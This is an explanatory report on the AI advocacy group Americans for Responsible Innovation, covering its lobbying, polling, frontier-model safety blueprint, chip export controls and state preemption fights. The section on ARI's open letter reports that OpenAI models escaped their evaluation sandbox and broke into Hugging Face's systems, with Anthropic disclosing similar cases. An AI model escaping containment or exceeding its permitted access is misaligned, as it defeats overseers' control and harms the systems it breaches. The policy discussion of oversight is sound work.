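# Americans for Responsible Innovation: its AI policies, campaigns, funding and critics

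## Who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and how it works

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that lobbies the US government on artificial intelligence. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. They launched it publicly on 6 March 2024 with the statement *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2024). ARI's *Team* page still listed Carson as president and Gastfriend as executive director in October 2026.

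Much of the group's work concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Laws often identify them by the computing power used to train them. Some developers of these models publish safety frameworks that describe how they test for severe risks and what they do when a model crosses a danger threshold. ARI wants binding federal standards for these frameworks and federal examiners to check that developers follow them. It also wants limits on sales of advanced AI chips abroad, especially to China.

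ARI has fought several attempts to preempt state AI laws, or override them with a federal law. *Our Priorities* says the group opposes preemption "until and unless strong federal guardrails provide adequate safeguards", so, at least in its stated position, it is open to accepting preemption in return for such safeguards.

### The people

Carson's career explains much of ARI's access. After Congress, he deployed to Iraq in 2008 and later served in the Pentagon as Under Secretary of the Army and acting Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness, according to *Brad Carson* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI. He was president of the University of Tulsa from 2021 to 2025, according to Coruzant's short profile *Brad Carson*, so he was still running the university when ARI launched.

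In the interview, Carson also argued that the public has disliked AI from the start, unlike electricity or the automobile, and that this dislike gives skeptics in both parties something to agree on. He wants rules on how companies design models as well as on how people deploy them, and he sees export controls as a way to keep the West's advantage in computing power. Gastfriend previously ran a digital health startup called DynamiCare Health.

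In October 2026 ARI listed 38 people, counting the founders, one non-resident fellow and an assistant for its political action committee. Many came from the offices that ARI now lobbies. Doug Calidas, the vice president who heads government affairs, was chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Mitch Kominsky, also a vice president, was technology counsel to Senator John Barrasso, a Republican. Rachel Hovde, a policy director, advised the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The six outside advisers, who include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Scott Aaronson and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, have no formal say in ARI's positions.

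### Legal form

ARI is a "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. It can lobby without limit, and it can do some election work as long as that isn't its main activity. It doesn't have to name its donors publicly.

Donors to an ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, which helps the charity raise money. In exchange, it may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. Advocacy groups often keep one organization of each type, so that the charity can raise tax-deductible donations for research and education while the 501(c)(4) does the lobbying. ARI's sister charity is the Center for Responsible Innovation.

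A super PAC, which exists to influence elections, may raise and spend unlimited sums on them, but it must disclose its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. In practice, a 501(c)(4) can do fairly similar work. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, nonprofits may run "issue ads" that name a candidate and assess the candidate's record on AI. If the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to file a yearly report with the tax authorities stating the total it raised.

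ARI names some of its donors and pledges in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* to take no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities. Carson also has a role at Public First Action, a separate election-focused group that takes money from the AI developer Anthropic.

ARI itself has a conventional PAC, with Gastfriend as treasurer. Unlike a super PAC, it can give money directly to candidates, but the law caps both the contributions it receives and those it makes. ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $162,500 in contributions received and $107,000 given to candidates and other committees in the year up to 3 June. Recipients included Suzanne Bonamici, a House Democrat from Oregon, and Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. These sums are small for an election year; NOTUS put the cash held by one pro-AI network of political groups at $70 million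 at the end of December.

### Focus areas and principles

ARI sorts its work into three areas and has changed how it describes the first since its launch. In March 2024 Carson and Gastfriend called it "current harms" and gave algorithmic bias and interference in elections as examples. By November 2026 ARI's home page, *AI Policy Advocacy in the Public Interest*, called it "Protecting Americans" and listed companion chatbots, scams, privacy and protections for minors. The new list probably appeals more to Republicans, who are hard to persuade about "algorithmic bias".

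National security has been one of ARI's areas from the beginning. It covers keeping the US lead in AI and defending against cyber, chemical and biological attacks that AI makes easier. The remaining area, emerging risks, concerns powerful systems that people misuse or that act against their developers' intentions (misalignment). Few groups in Washington try to work on all of these areas. People worried about deepfakes and those worried about engineered pandemics often have little patience for each other, and Carson has described bridging that gap as part of ARI's purpose.

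ARI's *Ten Principles for AI Policy* explains the thinking behind these areas. The principles are to navigate uncertainty, build "regulatory muscle", maintain America's lead, bring AI expertise into government, avoid regulatory capture, regulate according to risk, move quickly, counteract market concentration, ease the transition for workers whom AI displaces, and adopt AI in government responsibly. Several are uncontroversial, and ARI relies on a few of them in its later positions.

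Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. ARI worries that because most AI expertise is inside AI companies, officials rely on them for advice and come to share their view of the problem. The founders give this as a main reason for starting the group. They wanted to offer policymakers expertise from people with no financial stake. The same worry shaped ARI's August 2026 blueprint for federal rules, which would let private, government-accredited verifiers help examine developers only once a market exists "that can resist capture". The government would still make the final decisions.

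Under ARI's principle of regulating according to risk, policymakers would not apply a single rule to everything called AI. They would first separate the types of system, then look at what each is used for, and write rules only for those that pose specific dangers to the public. This lets ARI ask for strict treatment of a handful of frontier developers while asking little of everyone else. Where possible, ARI prefers voluntary tools, such as government purchasing and technical standards, to mandates. The August blueprint includes binding standards, which are consistent with that preference only if ARI thinks voluntary tools are not enough for frontier models.

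The principle of moving quickly contains another tension. ARI argues that if Congress does nothing, states and other countries will produce "a patchwork of regulations that make compliance more costly". Supporters of preemption make much the same complaint, but they disagree with ARI about the remedy. ARI wants a strong federal law and would leave the patchwork in place until one exists.

In its principles on uncertainty and regulatory muscle, ARI declines to rely on any one forecast of AI progress, from stagnation to runaway growth, and concludes that the government should build up staff, institutions and legal powers now, before anyone knows which forecast is right. For example, it wants Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, and write it into law. A skeptic could reply that institutions built for a danger that never arrives tend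 to find other things to regulate. ARI partly answers this in its principle on America's lead, where it warns against regulating so much that the US falls behind.

### Lobbying

ARI's registration as a lobbying organization took effect on 11 March 2024, five days after its launch. For the third quarter of that year, ARI (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses. Its two lobbyists were Calidas and Satya Thallam, a former White House budget official. They lobbied both chambers of Congress on AI governance in general and on the Commerce Department's funding bill, which would pay for much of the federal AI expertise that ARI wants.

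At that rate, a full year of lobbying would cost about $920,000. But that estimate relies on a single quarter from more than two years ago. It also leaves out a lot, because federal lobbying reports count contact with officials and the preparation for it, but not appeals to the general public or work in state capitals. ARI launched a 50-state policy push in September 2026.

ARI has since hired an outside lobbying firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2025), effective 19 November, lists Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones as lobbyists for ARI. Both used to work for Senator Maria Cantwell and for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation. Jones had also been chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission.

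ARI's preferred example of its results is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against AI-generated sexual exploitation and deepfake abuse that President Trump signed in May 2025. ARI's *Advocacy with an Impact* places the group "at the center of this fight". It also credits survivors, child safety advocates and members of both parties, so it's hard to say how much ARI's help was needed.

### An open letter: the OpenAI investigation

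ARI also works in public, often through letters with many signatories. One example dates from 30 July 2026. Two weeks earlier, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had disclosed a break-in to its systems and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own, according to the *Oversight Letter to OpenAI* (2026) from Rep. Casar's office. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models had escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

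Carson and Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, led a letter asking the Trump administration to investigate the OpenAI security incident with the support of independent auditors. In ARI's press release, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, MacKenzie said the aim was to find out how the breach occurred and assess the existing safeguards. ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) argues that this and similar incidents show frontier models behaving in ways their developers do not intend, and that an investigation would inform executive action beyond the order the administration issued on 2 June.

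According to MeriTalk, the other signatories included the AI safety organizations FAR.AI, Palisade Research and the Future of Life Institute, and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. On the same day, Anthropic happened to disclose similar incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, which supported the argument that the problem was not limited to one company.

ARI's *In the News* lists a Washington Post exclusive on the letter. The letter's effect on policy is much harder to trace, because many others were also responding to the incident. A week earlier, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) had reported that Trump's top technology adviser was following the matter, and had covered one bill to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. Dozens of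 public interest and left-leaning groups also sent Congress a separate appeal, which FedScoop covered in *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. If a federal inquiry did come, ARI could claim only a share of the credit.

### A commissioned poll: data centers

The same month ARI paid for a poll on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 2,202 registered voters from 17 to 19 July 2026 and asked which of several views came closest to their own. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the wording and the answers, shortened here:

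| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Data centers bring important benefits, and communities should support their construction | 14% |
| They bring benefits, but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules | 42% |
| The costs outweigh the benefits, and communities should limit construction | 29% |
| Not sure | 15% |

The headline finding of ARI's slide deck *Data Center National Polling* (2026) is that 71% of voters want stronger rules or limits on construction. That figure combines the 42% who think data centers are worth having, under rules, with the 29% who think their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. A data center company could just as fairly combine the 42% with another 14% and report that 56% of voters see benefits in data centers.

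ARI went further in its press release, *New Poll*, in which Stephanie Justice wrote that a majority of voters prefer strong rules to a freeze on projects. On the question above, more voters chose rules than any other answer, but their share was below half, even excluding unsure voters. The poll also asked voters which guardrails they favor, and those answers may support the claim better.

A poll like this can show how a broad sample of voters answered these exact questions. An outside company did the interviewing and ARI published the wording, so readers can check the headline against the question. The poll can't show how much voters care or what they would have chosen from a different set of answers, and the sponsor influences which answers are offered. The stated margin of error, ±2%, covers only sampling error, and wording can shift results far more. In Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026),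 a May 2026 poll, support for data centers swung by a net 31 points after voters learned that modern ones recycle their water.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university-based center with no campaign to run, surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July and reported the results in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026). It found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so support for regulation is not just a result of ARI's phrasing. But 61% opposed a data center near their home, up 12 points in four months. Some of those people might settle for disclosure and stronger rules, and others might want the moratorium that ARI says voters don't prefer.

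## Federal safety standards and chip export controls: what ARI asks for

On 10 August 2026 ARI released *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its plan for regulating frontier models. The plan responds to a gap in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, under which frontier developers publish safety frameworks. A developer could comply with these laws by publishing a weak framework and following it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, released shortly before the plan, argues more broadly that no law or proposal "requires that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks" of frontier AI. It adds that the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises since about 2024, with no outside rule to stop them.

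### Who falls under the blueprint

The blueprint applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

A developer that has done a run of 3×10²⁶ operations and spends $400 million a year on training meets both conditions. A second developer that has done a run of 2×10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold, is exempt if it spends $60 million a year. A third that uses more efficient methods to match the first developer's model with 5×10²⁵ operations is exempt however much it spends, because its run is half the threshold.

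For developers that meet both conditions, using a model inside the company counts as deployment. ARI wants this because a model can become dangerous before the public gets access to it.

### What developers and examiners would do

Each developer's safety framework would have to address five risk domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
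- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, including large influence operations
- autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control

For each domain, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also state which results require it to act and when it would notify the government.

A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and update them periodically. It could relax a technical requirement if safety research advanced, but it could never reduce the public's margin of safety. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator could require it of all developers at the next update. That might tempt some developers to keep quiet about their best safeguards, although a developer already paying for one may want its rivals to have the same expense.

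ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether that framework meets the federal minimum. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to spend one afternoon testing whether its model can help with biological weapons. It would pass the compliance check by doing that testing, but the framework could still fail the adequacy check because one afternoon may be far too little.

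Government examiners would test the models directly, and a standing team would inspect each developer's practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while inspections can catch a developer that never ran its own tests.

Private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) could later take over some of the compliance work, in three phases:

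1. The government does all the examining.
2. In each risk domain, the government and one accredited IVO both examine the developer. The developer picks the IVO.
3. Two IVOs examine each domain. The developer picks one and the government assigns the other.

A domain would move to the next phase only after the regulator certified that enough accredited IVOs existed. With all five domains in the last phase, each developer would face ten IVO examinations per cycle, a heavy workload for an IVO industry that barely exists. ARI accepts that the industry may never emerge, in which case the government would continue to do the examinations itself. Even in the last phase, the government would do a share of the examinations in every domain, and it would never delegate adequacy assurance.

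ARI proposes a separate reporting system for automated AI research, because AI that speeds up AI research could make models improve faster than a regulator can update its standards. ARI models the system on the reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every quarter, a developer would disclose measures such as the share of its research computing that runs autonomously and the share of the resulting work that a human checks. The developer would also report any major change within four business days of discovering it. Most of this information would stay confidential.

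Senior officials could order a developer to halt work on a model or withdraw it if it posed a danger that the standards don't cover. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Objections to the blueprint

Computing power is a poor proxy for what a model can do, as the developer with the 5×10²⁵ run shows, and ARI concedes this. It wants the regulator to review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually to define frontier models by their capabilities, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These changes would probably cover the efficient developer, but only after a review, and ARI doesn't say how often reviews would happen. It also doesn't propose reviewing the spending threshold, so the developer that spends $60 million could stay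 exempt.

Staffing is a harder problem. According to ARI's own principles, most AI expertise is inside AI companies. The government would also need the most examiners in the first phase, when it has had the least time to hire them. ARI proposes dedicated funding and special pay, perhaps through a national laboratory. It expects the government to have the competence for the work but not the capacity for its volume. This seems optimistic, because many suitable recruits work for the developers they would examine, and ARI also wants limits on movement between the government and those developers, which would make hiring harder.

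Those limits are meant to prevent capture. Because IVOs might go easy on the companies that pay them, ARI also proposes several other safeguards. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator. Examiners would rotate, and a marked disagreement between two of them would trigger a review. IVOs would lose any early protection from lawsuits once the government came to rely on their work. ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's revenue that can come from one developer. If the cap were 25%, an IVO with no other business would need at least four clients, but the blueprint is meant to apply to only "a handful" of developers. ARI says the regulator would adjust the cap to the size of the market, but in a market this small, a workable cap may be too loose to have much effect.

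Officials could also abuse the emergency powers. ARI would reserve them for named offices and require courts to find substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. It contrasts this with current practice, saying that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, with no published rules for either decision. ARI's proposal would give the government less discretion than that.

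However, an emergency order can last beyond the 72-hour limit if the government goes to court. It then stays in force until the court rules or a further period ends, and ARI doesn't specify how long that period would be. ARI also wants development or deployment to stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. This seems to allow a halt without an emergency or a judge's involvement, and developers might well object to it more than to the emergency powers.

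### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026, takes a different approach. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes duties that grow with a developer's size:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer with a run above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
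| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over 36 months | Also hire an IVO to assess whether its safeguards are good enough |

The developer that spends $400 million a year would spend $1.2 billion in three years. If its revenue were high enough, the bill would require a framework and a yearly audit, but no IVO would assess whether its safeguards were adequate. ARI would entirely exempt the developer that spends $60 million, but the bill would still require it to publish reports on its models. The bill therefore covers more developers than the blueprint but requires less of most of them.

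The bill also makes ARI's claim about proposals look too strong. It sets minimum requirements for frameworks and, for the largest developers, requires an adequacy check. But a private IVO would do that check, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Apart from the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law, ARI's main objections concern who decides whether to release a model. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson argued that the bill leaves AI companies to weigh the costs and benefits of deploying a high-risk model when they have a strong incentive to deploy it. He credited the bill with letting the government halt deployment afterward. ARI also objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

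The blueprint doesn't fully solve the problem Carson raised. It has no licensing step, so a developer would still make the initial decision to release, though under stopping conditions that have to satisfy the government. ARI is less strict with developers on emergency orders than the bill's sponsors are. Trahan's office describes provisional orders of up to 45 days and final orders of up to 90, and the developer has to request a hearing. ARI would require the government to go to court within three days.

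On 16 September 2026 ARI and 19 other organizations sent the Senate's leaders a shorter list of demands. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The letter omits the phases for IVOs and the quarterly research reports, perhaps because such a broad coalition would struggle to agree on them. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies all signed the letter, which says advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

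*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by early December, none of which had become law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, lacks the binding federal safety standards that ARI's coalition had called a minimum. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than the blueprint in one respect, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on IVOs for evaluations, but ARI thinks no healthy market for IVOs exists yet.

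The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, is closest to what ARI asked for. The government would set the standards, and its own evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. The draft also goes beyond the blueprint by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. ARI's rules specific to automated research, by contrast, are about disclosure. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in such a fast-moving field.

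The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers may therefore choose private auditors before Congress has created a system to accredit them.

### The argument over chip exports

ARI also wants to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Its argument depends on the assumption that chips limit what AI developers can do. Carson called access to them "the bottleneck" in China's AI development, in a statement MacKenzie quoted in *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*. In its letter to the Commerce Department (2025), ARI noted that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had made significant advances with fewer resources, and treated this as a warning of what the lab could do with more. But DeepSeek's advances could equally mean that chips constrain Chinese labs less than Carson thinks.

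The argument also requires the US and its allies to control the supply, because otherwise a ban only changes who makes the sale. They control important chipmaking machines, but their control over the chips themselves is less secure. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), the president approved sales of Nvidia's H200 after concluding that the Chinese company Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance.

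Finally, ARI argues that sales would shrink the American lead. Its main example was the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that the company was developing for China. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) noted that the chip would reportedly deliver half the performance of Nvidia's flagship at half the price, so a Chinese buyer could buy two. ARI's social media posts (2025) repeated the institute's estimate that a 31-fold US lead in computing power could fall below fourfold, or reverse, depending on how many chips Nvidia sold.

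Nvidia and other opponents of the controls reply that bans cost American companies revenue and push Chinese customers toward domestic suppliers, which then have more money to improve their chips. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes "major collateral damage" to US technology companies from controls on chipmaking equipment.

ARI answers that China is an unreliable customer anyway. In September 2025 China's internet regulator banned the country's largest technology companies from buying one of Nvidia's chips, according to MacKenzie's *China bans tech companies from buying Nvidia AI chips*. If Beijing steers its companies away from Nvidia, American sales can't do much to hold back Huawei. But the ban also complicates ARI's case, because a government that turns chips away may not regard them as much of a bottleneck. ARI's argument about revenue is stronger. Nvidia loses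 little by not selling to China while American buyers are waiting, and MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* quotes the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying of its chips that "everything's sold out".

### What happened on chips

In its first big request, a letter sent on a Friday in April 2025, ARI asked the Commerce Department to restrict the H20, a chip for which Chinese companies had placed $16 billion in orders. The following Tuesday the department confirmed that exporters would need licenses, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*. The confirmation came so soon that officials had probably settled most of this before the letter arrived. The administration later let sales resume despite a protest from 20 security experts and former officials, described in *20 national security experts urge Trump administration to restrict Nvidia H20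 sales*.

On 29 October 2025 ARI sent the administration a memo against exporting Blackwell chips. Soon afterward Trump said in a television interview that the US would keep the most advanced chips for itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025) welcomed this as a clear answer. On 8 December Trump allowed sales of the H200, a generation older than Blackwell, in return for a 25% fee. Carson told Reuters that this "puts our competitive edge up for sale".

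With American Compass, a conservative think tank, ARI also backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling to China. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* objected that this would revive key features of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had withdrawn. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

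In July 2026 senators put three more chip bills into the next defense bill, and ARI had endorsed all of them, according to Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their contents as of December:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in overseas data centers.
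- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules.

Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). They might have succeeded again if not for a scandal in November over Huang's relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson then said there was a growing consensus for limits (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). ARI had helped keep the bills on the agenda, but the scandal probably did more to advance them.

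On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach them to the defense bill and expected the text within days. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who had led the OpenAI letter with Carson, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Even if all three become law, ARI won't have everything it wanted, because the H200 sales that Carson condemned would remain legal under license unless Congress blocked them.

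## Why ARI opposes federal bans on state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws in several ways. A moratorium bans states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set period, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. A federal ceiling is a national rule that bars states from requiring more, and a federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed.

Suppose one state requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 24 hours, and another allows them 15 days. Congress then considers a federal deadline of 72 hours. How quickly a developer has to report an incident covered by both a state's rule and the federal one depends on the kind of law Congress passes:

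| Federal law | State with a 24-hour rule | State with a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, no federal deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
| Ceiling at 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Floor at 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |

ARI wants a federal minimum standard that states can exceed, with limited preemption. Its August blueprint would let compliance with a federal duty satisfy a state duty only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. A developer that reported to the federal regulator within 72 hours would have nothing more to file in a state with a 15-day reporting deadline, but would still have to meet the deadline in a state that required a report within 24 hours. If the federal rule covered only stolen models and a state's rule also covered loss of control, the state's rule would still apply to the latter.

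This small concession spares developers some duplicate paperwork, but they must still meet any stricter duty and get no immunity under other state laws. It could also be hard to apply, because one rule can be stronger in some respects and weaker in others. For example, the federal report might be fast but confidential, while the state with the 15-day rule publishes the reports it receives. The blueprint has no test for which rule protects people better, so courts would probably have to create one.

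### The argument and the replies to it

ARI claims that Congress is slow to regulate technology and that states have acted as a backstop in the meantime. If so, blocking state laws without strong federal rules would leave a gap that Congress is unlikely to fill soon.

Carson took this argument to the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 March 2026. His example was Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress passed it when only 7% of Americans had internet access. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he called Section 230 a "meta-law", meaning a law that settles who will govern a new industry rather than how they will govern it.

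Carson argued that Section 230 kept both courts and legislatures from developing rules for platforms. Courts never worked out ordinary liability rules, especially after *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 ruling that protected platforms even when they knew about specific harmful posts. Section 230 also preempted state efforts before anyone could test them, and Congress could rarely agree on amendments. Carson warned that "the first meta-law often becomes the last major law", since the groups it empowers can then block attempts to correct it.

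The analogy is imperfect because Section 230 has no end date, while the main proposals to freeze state AI laws would have lasted ten years or three. When a freeze expires, states regain their powers unless Congress acts, so delay in Congress would then help the states. Carson also said that preemption would stop states from applying their tort law, under which people sue for harm. But according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the 2025 moratorium would have exempted generally applicable laws. These normally include negligence law.

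Carson told the senators that a federal framework could justify preemption, and that it might include liability standards that vary with risk, compulsory insurance, and legal safe harbors for companies that pass a third-party review. In its blueprint five months later, ARI ruled out safe harbors for developers that pass an examination, so it seems to require more in return for preemption than it did before.

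Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that federal laws are hard to pass but thinks this is a reason to fix a flawed bill rather than reject it. The bill he had in mind was the Great American AI Act, which Reps. Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June 2026. He considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it preempted state laws so broadly that it would be harmful overall.

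He argues in part that states can't regulate AI well. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, but the developers pay the auditors, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Auditors could compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Rejecting federal bills also leaves the executive branch to improvise, as it did in June when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

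Bullock would accept a one-to-one trade, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replace state rules on the same subjects. ARI would still want states to be free to go further. Its position makes a bill harder to pass, because a federal minimum gives supporters of a single national standard little of what they want. But if Congress is slow to act, federal limits on state rules set in 2026 could remain in force long after they are outdated, as Bullock himself worried when he assessed the June draft. Frontier models now change within months, and Congress has yet to pass its first law on frontier safety, so ARI's insistence on a federal minimum seems reasonable even if it loses the bill some votes.

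A different objection to the claim that states are a useful backstop, published in Lawfare, is that one state's training requirements would apply to the whole country. A company can offer different products in different states, but it can't easily train a separate model for each. The objection applies particularly to California, because developers would not want to lose its many users. Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, warned a House committee about "parochial, unneighborly state laws" that stall AI development.

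ARI's plan doesn't remove this problem, because under a federal floor California could still set a stricter training rule that people in Ohio never voted on. The objection is weaker against rules about publishing safety frameworks or reporting incidents, because a developer can comply with those without changing the model. Most of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers is of that kind.

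Supporters of preemption also argue that a gap in regulation would cost less than a patchwork of state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption.

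So roughly 94% of the savings depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much taxable income would rise with faster adoption. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, and revenue changed in proportion, the total would fall to about $320 billion. The figure also covers only the federal budget, not what companies spend on compliance or what state laws are worth to the people they protect.

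A coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, makes a more modest case for temporary preemption, arguing that large firms may be able to absorb the cost of inconsistent state rules but startups can't. This is a good argument against broad laws that cover ordinary businesses. It is weaker against frontier safety laws, which apply to few companies and differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical.

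### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Obernolte described the ban as a stopgap while Congress prepared its own rules. In June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states asked Congress to drop the ban. They were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent.

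Accounts of who organized the letter differ. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*, published a year later, says that ARI led it. At the time, the Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* named the coalition itself, ARI, Encode, Common Sense and Mothers Against Media Addiction as organizers. ARI's own announcement, MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, doesn't say that ARI organized the letter. ARI was probably one of several organizers. In the same announcement, Carson said there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws alongside a federal framework, so ARI has been open to limited preemption since at least then.

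Many others opposed the ban. Dozens of state attorneys general had already written to Congress, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the budget bill, admitted that she hadn't known it contained the ban and would have voted no if she had. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

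Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. Supporters tried to attach it to the annual defense bill but failed. This time, 280 state lawmakers signed a protest letter, which the news item *State lawmakers beg Congress to let them keep regulating AI* credits to ARI. Thirty-six attorneys general sent a separate letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General announced in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

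President Trump then acted without Congress. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so his order of 11 December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

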